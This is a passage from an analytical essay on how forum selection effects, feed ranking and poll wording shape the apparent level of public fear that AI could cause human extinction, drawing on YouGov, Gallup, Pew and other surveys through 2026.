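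Dividing the audience's odds of agreement by another group's odds gives a rough estimate of the joining ratio, if the other group resembles the people the audience came from.

| Who answered | Date | Agreed | Odds | Audience's odds ÷ this group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience before the talk (Kestin and Soares) | March 2026 | 93% | 13.3 | – |
| US voters (Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute) | July 2023 | 70% | 2.3 | 5.7 |
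| US adults (Rethink Priorities) | June 2023 | 59% | 1.4 | 9.2 |
| Harvard undergraduates (Hirabayashi and colleagues) | April 2024 | about 40% | 0.7 | 20 |

By these figures, the joining ratio of 5 in the worked example was modest. But none of the three groups matches the audience well. Undergraduates are the worst match, despite the shared location, because they made up only 4 of the 89 people. Half of the 89 worked outside academia, and 13 were retired. The talk's publicity went mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and a bookshop's mailing list, so the people who heard about it may have differed from the average American voter before any of them decided to attend.

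Another problem is that both national polls took place more than two years before the talk, and agreement may have grown since. If 80% of the public would have agreed by March 2026, the odds would have been 4 to 1, and the ratio would be 3.3 instead of between 5.7 and 9.2. Even then, the filter would be strong. Agreement also varies by country, from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea in a UK government survey. Public First found that 48% of people in Britain agreed.

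Respondents to the undergraduate survey were also self-selected. Hirabayashi and colleagues sent it to every Harvard undergraduate, and computer science students were overrepresented among those who replied. The researchers suggest that people interested in technology are more likely to open a survey about AI. Students who had taken a class on AI were also more likely to agree with the statement than those who hadn't, so the figure for all undergraduates may be somewhat below 40%.

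Agreeing with the statement doesn't require much alarm. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably want governments to reduce it. In Rethink Priorities' poll, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, and the median was 15%. The Harvard audience's median estimate was between 40% and 60%, but the audience was asked about severe and permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and was told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. When 1,321 AI researchers answered a version without that assumption in 2023, their median was 5%. The differences in wording make these numbers hard to compare exactly, but the audience seems to have been more unusual in how likely it thought catastrophe was than in its support for a widely accepted statement.

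### What the talk added

Joining a group can also change people's minds, so a comparison between members and outsiders mixes that effect with selection. The Harvard event partly separates the two, because the audience answered the same questions before and after. In between, they heard Nate Soares, one of the book's authors, speak for 13 minutes, watched Greg Kestin question him and raise counterarguments for 35 minutes, and then asked questions of their own.

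Agreement with the statement rose from 93% before the event to 96% after it, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Overall agreement had little room to rise, but it was already 23 points above the figure for voters before the event, so most of the difference was there from the start.

The mean estimate of the risk also rose, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time and 6 chose a lower one. Kestin and Soares report a larger rise in the median, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another.

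Newcomers' estimates moved the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, but the group is too small to show a pattern. Before the talk, though, people's estimates did not correlate significantly with how much they had heard or read about the arguments. If reading about AI risk had alarmed this audience, the well-read would presumably have arrived more alarmed than the newcomers. It seems more likely that people came because they were already worried, though a sample of 89 is too small to rule out a modest effect of reading.

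The design has serious limits as a test of persuasion. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. No comparison group heard a different speaker, and people who have just listened to an hour of argument may give the answer that seems expected of them, even anonymously. About 180 people attended, and the matched results leave out half of them. Nobody surveyed the same people again a month later. But a forum member may read similar arguments every day for years, so the effect of one evening could understate the effect of membership.

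### Who posts

A small share of users writes most of the content on Twitter (now X), a pattern called participation inequality. Pew Research Center's *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019) reported that the most prolific 10% of American adult users wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults. Pew's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* tracked the public accounts of 917 adults who had shared their account names in a survey, using tweets from June to September 2021. The most active quarter wrote 97% of the group's tweets, with a median of 65 a month, while the median for everyone else was zero. Political content online may be just as concentrated. University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) reports that 10% of users produce over 90% of it.

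These numbers show that a visitor hears from very few people, but not that those people have unusual opinions. If alarmed and unalarmed members were equally likely to be prolific, the posting ratio would be 1, however unequal participation was. Pew found that heavy and light tweeters were fairly similar in their basic attitudes and demographics. The main exception was age, with 44% of the heavy tweeters under 30, compared with 20% of the light ones.

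The inequality does make bias easy to produce. In Pew's 2021 figures, the average member of the most active quarter wrote about 97 times as much as the average member of the rest. Light users contribute so little that the posting ratio depends almost entirely on who is in the heavy group. To get a posting ratio of 3, alarmed members would have to be roughly three times as likely as other members to be heavy posters. That is conceivable when one side thinks lives are at stake. Heavy tweeters were also much more likely than light ones to use Twitter to express their opinions (77% to 29%), though only 17% called that their main reason for using it.

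In a 2024 review of research from psychology and political science, Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel argue that the norms people see on social media are often more extreme than those offline, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users*. They say this leads readers to form false beliefs about what others think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. In an article archived as News Sniffer's *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?*, Van Bavel describes the result as a warped image created by a very small group of highly active users.

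According to Knowt's *Funhouse Mirror Factory*, a set of study notes on the review, 3% of active accounts are toxic and produce 33% of all content. If the notes are accurate, the average toxic account posts about 16 times as much as the average other account. So the posting ratio can be close to 1 for ordinary attitudes, as in Pew's data, and very large for abusive behaviour. The ratio for alarm about AI could be anywhere in between, but none of these studies measured it. Pew looked at tweets on all subjects, and the review covers topics such as political hostility and misinformation.

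### What ranking shows

Engagement ranking orders posts by the clicks, replies and votes they attract or are expected to attract. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking algorithm favoured emotional posts. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated both sets in random order, without being told which was which.

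Both sets of tweets reflect the person's choice of accounts to follow, so a difference between them mostly shows the effect of ranking. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings are spread), as well as more anxiety, by 0.23, and more sadness, by 0.22. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants liked the algorithm's tweets only slightly more overall, and they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones, so the algorithm wasn't simply giving them what they said they wanted.

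A standard approximation, multiplying these differences by 1.81 and taking the exponential, converts them into odds ratios of about 1.5 for anxiety and 2.3 for anger. A ranking ratio of 1.5 is therefore realistic if Twitter treats alarmed posts about AI like anxious posts in general, which Milli and colleagues didn't test. Their participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and rated only ten tweets from each feed. Readers reported feeling both happier and more anxious after seeing the algorithm's choices, each by 0.12 standard deviations, so the algorithm might also promote excited posts about AI breakthroughs.

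Ranking posts by votes can favour the alarmed even without an algorithm that predicts anyone's reactions. In the worked example, 200 of the 360 members were alarmed. If every member voted for the posts they agreed with, an alarmed post would get 200 votes and an unalarmed one 160, a ratio of 1.25. The joining filter would then affect both who writes the posts and who votes on them.

Research on headlines supports this case less strongly than the saying "if it bleeds, it leads" suggests. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed experiments by Upworthy, a website that showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story between 2013 and 2015. The main analysis covered 12,448 experiments with about 2.8 million clicks. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive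 word lowered it by 1.0%.

The increase of 2.3% is relative, so it would raise Upworthy's average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. That effect alone corresponds to a ranking ratio of 1.02. Words associated with fear lowered the click rate, although Robertson and colleagues had predicted they would raise it. Words associated with sadness raised it, and the result for anger was inconclusive. Alarm about AI is largely fear, so a critic can't assume that frightening headlines get more clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people share a story publicly than when they click on it privately. If so, alarm would gain more from replies and reposts than from clicks.

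On AI, Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* collects anecdotes from journalists. A Guardian writer said in 2023 that his paper's article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its article on best-case ones. That is a far larger gap than a few gloomy words would produce, judging by Upworthy's experiments. But these were two different articles, so the gap could reflect the writing, the people quoted or where each appeared on the website. The investor Ian Hogarth said that his essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. Both anecdotes were chosen by a writer who considers the panic unjustified and was looking for its causes, and who had little reason to include a doom article that nobody read.

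### Readers don't correct for the filters

The filters are more misleading because readers don't seem to allow for them. In three surveys of representative samples of Americans (1,090 respondents in total), people estimated on average that 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments. According to *People Overestimate How Many Social Media Users Post Harmful Content*, most such content comes from small but highly active groups. Respondents apparently saw many toxic comments and assumed that nearly as many people had written them. In an experiment, overestimating the number of such users made people feel worse and think that the country was in greater moral decline.

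Readers can also misjudge how strongly a writer feels. The psychologist William Brady asked people on Twitter how outraged they had been when they wrote a post, then asked others to judge the same posts. They saw more outrage than the writers had reported. If alarm works the same way, a visitor to an AI forum overestimates both how many people are frightened and how frightened each one is. But these studies concern toxic comments, false news and moral outrage, and fear of a technology may be easier to judge.

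### Which arguments get written

The formula counts people and posts, but it leaves out another filter, which affects which arguments get made. In his 2023 essay *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere explained his unease with estimates as high as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He argued that a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community had put comparable effort into finding counterarguments. He still considered the risk important.

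A student who is convinced by the case for an AI catastrophe may take a job in AI safety and spend ten years improving that case. One who finds it unpersuasive will probably go into an unrelated field and is unlikely to spend her free time writing a rebuttal. Over time, the written arguments pile up on one side. A newcomer who reads them all carefully and without prejudice can then become alarmed even if there are equally good objections that nobody has written down. Ranking only changes which existing posts a reader sees, whereas this process changes which arguments get written and also adds to the number of alarmed people.

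Money strengthens the effect. Freethink reports that donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, have put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI safety work. It credits three of the largest funders with the growth of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. Some of that money pays people to write. Repetition adds to the impression too, because ten people can seem to have reached the same argument independently when nine of them learned it from the tenth.

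One good reply is that AI companies are much richer than AI safety charities and pay many people to explain why their products are useful and safe, so reassurance may be more common than alarm outside the forums. Another is that fear can stop people from sharing alarming arguments. Someone who knew a simple way to build a dangerous system would know a compelling reason to worry, but would have an equally compelling reason to keep it secret.

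The most important reply is that this sort of selection is normal in any specialised field. People who think volcanoes are harmless don't become volcanologists, and that doesn't make the literature on eruptions less reliable. But volcanologists can check their warnings against past eruptions, and nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way. Sempere's point is a good reason to give little weight to the number of alarming arguments or the confidence of the people who make them, but it doesn't show that any particular argument is wrong.

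### A fixed filter doesn't create a trend

Fixed filters explain a high level of alarm on a forum, but not an increase in it. If the public has not become more alarmed, alarm on the front page can increase only if at least one of the ratios does.

The ratios might have increased. As a forum grows gloomier, its calmer members may leave or stop posting, and more paid writers may arrive. But the ratios could just as easily have decreased. Now that AI is an everyday tool, many people join AI forums for practical help, which brings the joining ratio closer to 1. If enough of them joined, a forum could even become calmer while the public became more worried. Although Freethink complains about panic, it reports that the mood around AI had shifted over the previous year from threat towards opportunity.

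A reader can see growing alarm about AI even when neither the public nor the forum has changed. Algorithms like Twitter's choose posts by predicting what each user will engage with. Someone who clicks on one post about AI and extinction may be shown three the next day, and if they read those, they will probably get more. Alarm will seem to them to be spreading quickly, though only their own feed has changed. Milli and colleagues collected each participant's feed over a short period, so their study can't show how much this happens. But it would explain why two people who use the same site can sincerely disagree about how opinion is changing.

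If a poll gives the population's odds, we can use the formula to calculate how much the filters must have changed. Suppose the alarmed share of posts on a forum rose from 60% to 75%, with alarm defined as in Pew's question on excitement and concern. The forum's odds would have doubled, from 1.5 to 3. Between 2021 and 2023, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% to 52%, which multiplied the public's odds by 1.84. If the forum changed during that period, the filters' combined ratio would have had to rise by only about 8%. Pew's figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, so if the forum changed between those years, the combined ratio would have had to double.

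## Whether fear of catastrophe has grown or only dislike of AI

The polls cited to show that alarm is growing mostly measure general worry, and people can come to dislike AI for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. A translator who has lost half her clients to chatbots may tell a pollster that she is more concerned than excited about AI and still find talk of extinction silly. Extinction is a common subject on LessWrong and similar forums. If the public has only come to dislike AI more, a growing fear of extinction on those forums can't simply reflect the public mood. This section therefore uses "alarm" to mean expecting catastrophe.

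### YouGov's question since 2023

For three years YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It first asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023 (YouGov, 2023), and it asked 1,989 that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the result for late 2024. YouGov has two results for 2025, and YouGov (2026) reports the result for last spring.

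| Date | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 19% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 18% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 18% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 16% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 18% | 45% |

Fear of extinction fell by 10 points between April 2023 and December 2024, then rose by 9 points by April 2026. The recent polls had about 1,100 respondents and margins of error of nearly 4 points, so a difference between two of them is unlikely to be due to chance if it is more than about 5.4 points. Both changes are larger than that. Fear of extinction has therefore grown since the end of 2024, but in April 2026 it was almost the same as in April 2023.

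The share who are very concerned is between 16% and 19% wherever the table gives it, so there is no sign that this group is growing. But the share who are not very or not at all concerned fell from 47% in November 2023 to 38% in April 2026. Most of that drop was matched by a rise in "not sure" answers, from 11% to 18%.

The first reading may have been unusually high. YouGov took it just after more than a thousand technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the preceding question quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". After complaints on social media, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people a few days later. It moved the question about the pause to after the one about extinction, listed AI among nine possible causes, and let respondents say that it was impossible for AI to end humanity. The result was again 46%.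 The order of the questions evidently mattered little, but news of the letter could have raised both figures. If it did, the series understates how much fear has grown since.

The series also starts too late to cover most of the first rise in general worry, between December 2022 and August 2023. Answers to an older question suggest that fear of extinction had already increased by then. Monmouth University asked Americans in 2015 and again in January 2023 whether they worried that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% to 55%. Two readings eight years apart can't show when the rise happened, and the second came only two months after the release of ChatGPT. The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey has tracked American attitudes to AI since 2021, but it concentrates on whether AI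 systems could have feelings and deserve moral consideration, so it adds little about extinction.

### Fear and dislike have mostly moved together

In polls by Gallup and YouGov, dislike of AI and fear of catastrophe have risen and fallen roughly together. The share of Americans telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell after 2023 and was back to about its 2023 level by 2026, and concern about extinction in YouGov's polls followed almost the same path. Between December 2024 and June 2025, YouGov found that the share expecting AI's effects on society to be negative rose by 13 points and concern about extinction rose by 7.

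Extinction is still far from the main reason for their dislike. In April 2026, YouGov also asked about fifteen other possible harms. Misleading fake video and audio came first, with 63% very concerned, and 45% were very concerned about AI replacing human jobs. The reinforcement of social biases came last, at 37%, which is still about twice the figure for extinction. People who have come to dislike AI for these everyday reasons may give gloomier answers to every question about it, including the one about extinction. In that case, the 9-point rise would partly reflect dislike of AI rather than more people being convinced by an argument for catastrophe.

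Young adults seem to have turned against AI while becoming less afraid that it will kill everyone. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Three years later, the figures were 43% and 44%, even though general worry about AI has grown fastest among the young.

The 2026 poll included only 282 people under 30 and 209 aged 65 or over. With similar numbers in 2023, chance could explain a change of about 12 points in either group. The figure for the younger group fell by 17 points and the figure for the older group rose by 14, so both changes are probably real, though either could be much smaller than it looks. In August 2025, under-30s were still about twice as likely as over-65s to put AI among the most likely causes of extinction (21% to 11%), according to YouGov (2025).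 Another poll with the usual question would show whether the age gap has closed.

People can also fear extinction from AI without disliking it. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Yet in June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, and 27% expected a negative one. The polls are two years apart, and the first group of users was probably younger than average. But the results are easy to reconcile, because someone impressed by what a chatbot can do has reason both to like it and to worry about what its successors might do.

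### Liberals and conservatives

The national figures hide a large rise in fear among liberals. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern that AI will end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives, it went from 45% to 44%.

If each poll included about 300 liberals, chance could explain a difference of roughly 10 points but is unlikely to explain their 19-point rise. The margin is similar for conservatives, so the true share among them could have risen or fallen by several points even though the polled figure stayed flat.

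These figures allow only a rough estimate of how much this raised the national total. If three in ten Americans are liberal and a third are conservative, liberals would have added 5.7 points to the total and conservatives would have subtracted 0.3. The total would then have risen by about 5 points if concern among everyone else had not changed. That gives about 48% for September 2026 if the comparison starts from November 2023, and 51% if it starts from April 2023. November fits better because liberals and conservatives were both below April's total of 46%, so about half of everyone else would have had to be concerned to reach that average.

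Either estimate would be the highest in the series. But 48% is only 3 points above the April 2026 reading, a difference that chance could explain. The calculation also assumes that YouGov kept its usual wording, as its direct comparison with 2023 implies, and moderates could have moved in either direction.

The split between left and right may have opened very recently. In April 2026, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending humanity. The gap between the two parties was well within sampling error. A month earlier, the right had seemed more fearful. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52% of 1,004 registered voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, including 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters. Party and ideology overlap imperfectly,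 and fearing that AI will take control is different from fearing that it will end humanity. Still, a large gap between left and right on AI catastrophe was not obvious in the spring.

One possible reason for the change is that conservatives distrust the people giving the warnings. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing and conservatives didn't, although Musk has been a prominent ally of the Republicans. Respondents supported the six safety policies in the test whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so conservatives who rejected the warning may still have supported regulation.

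Another reason could be that liberals distrust the Trump administration to control AI, as the reversal in Rutgers' figures on confidence suggests. If so, liberal fear should fall under a Democratic president. If the messenger matters instead, a warning from a general or a pastor might move conservatives too.

Alarm has still grown if it grew only among liberals or only among conservatives, and a national rise of 5 points would mean more than ten million additional worried adults. But one-sided growth weakens the interpretation that AI's new abilities are so plainly dangerous that everyone who hears about them becomes more afraid. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress, and YouGov detected a change in only one. This doesn't show which group judged the danger better.

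It could also make alarm grow faster online than among the public, even if forums don't select for alarmed people. If a forum's members were 60% liberal, 10% conservative and 30% neither, and thought like other people with the same politics, the liberal rise would increase fear of extinction there by about 11 points, twice the national increase. Members who saw this change could reasonably believe that the whole country was changing as fast.

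### How wide the split looks depends on the question

Public First, a research firm, polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the results by how people voted in 2024:

| Risk of AI destroying humanity | All adults | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 20% | 17% | 26% |
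| Moderate | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Total, moderate or more | 63% | 61% | 72% |

The left and the right are equally likely to consider catastrophe nearly certain. The gap between them is 9 points when "significant" answers are included and 11 when "moderate" answers are added. The gap was 14 points on pausing AI development, which 58% of the left and 44% of the right favoured. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, concluded that both sides have the same fear, and its table supports that better than YouGov's comparison does.

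Two YouGov polls from the same week give different impressions of how partisan views on AI are. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that these views didn't closely follow partisanship, based on YouGov's interviews with 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. In the poll that YouGov began on the 18th, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. CBS was summarising a whole questionnaire, including questions on medicine and competition with China, whereas the 24-point gap comes from one answer to one question. Democrats and Republicans may well agree that AI brings both benefits and dangers, but disagree about whether the dangers are "very serious", the strongest answer offered.

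### Why polls taken a few weeks apart disagree

Quinnipiac's 73% is far higher than the 33% in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll mainly because it includes milder answers. Politico's 63% does too. Only 37% of Politico's respondents called the risk significant or almost certain, which is close to the share who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned. Apparently about a third of Americans, or slightly more, consider the danger serious.

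| Poll (2026) | What people judged | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| Politico/Public First, September | Risk of AI destroying humanity | Moderate or higher | 63% |
| Fox News, February–March | AI will eventually take control of humans | Extremely or very concerned | 52% |
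| YouGov, March–April | AI will cause the end of the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 45% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Risk of human extinction from AI | High | 33% |
| Jain, May–June | Human extinction because of AI | Likely | 27% |

Suppose Gwen puts the chance of AI ending humanity at 5%. She would probably tell Quinnipiac that she was somewhat concerned, and she might tell Politico that the risk was moderate, because a one-in-twenty chance of everyone dying isn't small. But she wouldn't call extinction likely, and she might hesitate to call the risk high. The same belief therefore counts as alarm in two of these four polls.

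"Concerned" is especially ambiguous because some people use it to say how probable an event is, and others to say how terrible it would be. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* turns a judgement about risk into an emotion. Politico asked people to rate a danger, and a person can rate a danger as moderate without fearing it.

The answer options also affect the results. Fox offered "extremely", "very", "not very" and "not at all" concerned. Someone mildly concerned had to choose between "very" and "not very", so Fox's 52% probably includes people who would have picked "somewhat" from Quinnipiac's list. YouGov let respondents answer "not sure", and 18% did, while only about 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer. If the unsure respondents had split like everyone else, YouGov's 45% would have been 54%.

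Prompting means putting an idea into people's heads by asking about it. A YouGov poll from April 2023 is a clear example. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race. For nuclear weapons, the figure was 66%. Concern about extinction in general should be at least as high as concern about any one cause, but naming a vivid cause made extinction easier to imagine and therefore more worrying.

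YouGov found a similar pattern in early 2026. 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and a few weeks later 45% were concerned that AI would. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Agreement bias is the tendency to say yes, or to choose the more agreeable answer, whatever the question. In the 2023 poll, 25% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and one in ten were that concerned about all nine causes in the poll. Some of that tenth may be sincere and very anxious. If none are, removing them all would lower the figure for AI from 46% to 40%, and for aliens from 25% to 17%. Agreement bias could therefore explain several percentage points of the concern about AI, but not most of it.

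Wording has less influence on some questions. YouGov randomly gave each person one of three versions of its question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% among people who saw no arguments, 61% among those who saw the technology leaders' warning, and 60% among those who saw both the warning and the critics' reply. People seem to find it easier to decide whether they would like a pause than to rate their concern about an event nobody has experienced.

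The word "threat" also doesn't specify who would do the harm. Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own, and 52% said humans while 33% said the agents. CBS News also found that more people worried about misuse than about AI models acting by themselves, though most worried about both. Many of the 73% may therefore be thinking of wars and engineered diseases. A forum that mainly discusses AI escaping human control would be a poor fit for them, even though the same poll would count both them and the forum's members as alarmed.

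Comparing polls with different wording can show either a rise or a fall, depending on which polls are chosen. Quinnipiac's 73% from September 2026 is 18 points above Monmouth's 55% from January 2023, but 3 points below the 76% of voters who, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute reported in July 2023, believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

### When AI has to compete with other dangers

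All of these questions name AI. Far fewer people appear alarmed about AI when pollsters ask an open question, in which people write down whatever comes to mind, or a competitive one, which lists AI alongside other dangers.

In spring 2023, around the time that YouGov found 46% concerned, Rethink Priorities asked American adults which danger was most likely to cause human extinction. An estimated 4% chose AI, fewer than chose any of the four other specific threats listed. Rethink Priorities also estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. YouGov's question has no time limit, so people who expect AI to destroy humanity centuries from now could also say they are concerned.

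Rethink Priorities asked the open-ended question later and in another country, Britain. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, it asked 1,452 adults to list the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next hundred years, and 9% mentioned AI.

The closest thing to a repeat is a question YouGov asked 1,128 American adult citizens in August 2025. Respondents could choose up to three of eleven dangers as the most likely causes of extinction. AI came fifth, with 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%).

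The apparent fourfold rise, from 4% to 9% to 16% in little more than two years, could come entirely from differences between the polls. The Americans polled in 2023 had to choose a single danger, those polled in 2025 could choose three, and the British had no list to remind them of AI. YouGov labels its version a tracking question, so its other results would be a much better guide to change than any comparison with Rethink Priorities.

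Questions that make people choose among dangers have their own bias, because a strong fear of one danger can push out another. In August 2025, 12% of Democrats chose AI, compared with 18% of Republicans, but 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Respondents could choose only three dangers, so a Democrat who chose nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic couldn't also choose AI, however much she feared it. The question therefore shows which dangers people put first, but not how many people fear a danger outside their top three.

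Even so, the format doesn't fully explain the low figures for AI. Alien invasion fell from 25% in the 2023 poll, where people rated each danger separately, to 2% in the 2025 question, where they chose among dangers, which suggests that hardly anyone had taken it seriously. AI fell far less proportionally, from 43% who were concerned in June 2025 to 16% who chose it two months later. A sizeable minority of Americans rank AI among the likeliest ways for humanity to end, and a larger group will express concern about it if a pollster brings it up.

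Britons were similarly restrained in the autumn of 2023, when their government was hosting an international AI safety summit and the press was full of warnings about human survival. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that when asked about AI, 18% thought first of the risk to humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs. The figures were essentially the same when YouGov last asked.

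## Whether the worry is a priority for people and outlasts the news

Someone who tells a pollster that AI worries them may not have thought about it all week, while the regulars on an AI forum think about it most days. A poll could therefore find as much fear among the public as on a forum, even if that fear played almost no part in most people's lives. This section first treats alarm as the priority people give the worry, and later as what they do about it.

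In the poll of registered voters that Jain described, taken in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction likely without putting AI in their top two. That means about 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else, so expecting extinction seems to make voters hardly any more likely to prioritise AI. Rounding makes these shares rough, but a strong link would have produced a much larger overlap.

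The same figures imply that about two-thirds of the voters who did prioritise AI didn't think extinction was likely. They presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

### Why people rank a feared catastrophe so low

Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. He compares it to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Polls showed in advance that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022. In his own poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the industries already most exposed to AI. This result fits his explanation, but it covers only two industries, and people resented factory automation long before chatbots.

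Another explanation is helplessness. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks and mentions the killer robots of *Terminator*. He says of where AI is heading, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Someone who feels that way has little reason to rank AI above petrol prices as a concern, even if it frightens him.

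If Jain is right, AI will become a priority once it harms enough people. But if helplessness is the main obstacle, AI may not become a priority until someone also offers a remedy that voters believe in.

It's also possible that many of the 27% don't really expect extinction. Ticking "likely" takes a second and has no consequences, and a respondent who had never considered the question before has no settled belief to act on.

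### AI's place among other issues

Polls give very different impressions of how much AI matters to people, depending on how much help the question gives them:

| Poll (2026) | How people answered | What they chose | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Named the country's most important problem | Advancement of computers or technology | 1% |
| Ipsos, August (Britain) | Named the most important issue | AI or technology | 1% |
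| Ipsos, January (Britain) | Named the most important issue and any others | AI or technology | 2% |
| YouGov, January (Britain) | Picked up to three issues from a list | Technology and AI | 5% |
| Jain, May–June | Gave their top two issues | AI | 6% |
| National Herald (AP-NORC), before the midterms | Said which tasks should be high priorities for Congress | New laws regulating AI | About 40% |
| CBS News exit poll, November | Said what was a major factor in their vote | AI data centres | Over 50% |

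The best evidence on whether AI's rank has risen is an open-ended question that Gallup asks Americans every month. According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the category closest to AI was below half a percent in March, May, June and July 2026, and at 1% in April, August and September. In a sample of a thousand, the difference between 0.4% and 1% is six people, so chance could easily explain these changes. The poll could have detected a rise from 1% to a little over 2%, but no such rise occurred.

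Answers to Gallup's question can change suddenly when a problem affects people directly. Between October 2007 and February 2009, as the financial crisis spread, the share naming an economic problem rose from 22% to 86%. The share naming AI has not risen in a comparable way.

But more than 1% of people may worry about AI, because the question asks for the *most* important problem and people rarely name second-tier worries in response. In September, crime, education and climate change were also at 1% each, while 30% of respondents named the government or poor leadership and 13% the cost of living. Some concern about AI may also be counted under other categories, since a programmer whose employer replaced her with software might well answer "unemployment". In the United States, few answers could be of this kind, because unemployment was itself at 1%.

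British figures are just as low. In Ipsos' *Issues Index January 2026* (2026), 2% of 1,004 adults interviewed by telephone mentioned AI or technology when naming the main issue and any others, level with council tax and far behind immigration at 41%. Less than 0.5% called AI the single most important issue. That share rounds up to 1% in Ipsos' *Issues Index August 2026* (2026), but it represents only five people out of 995. Offering people a list of issues can raise the figure. In January 2026, 5% of 2,121 British adults chose "Technology and AI" when YouGov (2026) let them pick up to three issues from a list.

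Many more people call AI a priority when they can choose any number of issues. In an Associated Press and NORC poll reported in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, around four in ten registered voters wanted Congress to prioritise new AI laws. About as many wanted it to prioritise investigating the Trump administration, and fewer wanted it to prioritise ending military aid to Israel. About eight in ten wanted Congress to prioritise lower living costs, and seven in ten an end to the war with Iran.

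UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* reports that AI regulation ranked directly after immigration and petrol prices in a September poll by Emerson. This is a news site's summary of another outlet's article, so it deserves little weight, but the result is plausible for a question that names AI. Ranks can also be misleading, because in an open-ended Pew survey cited in the same article, government ethics ranked second, after the economy, though only 9% of voters named it.

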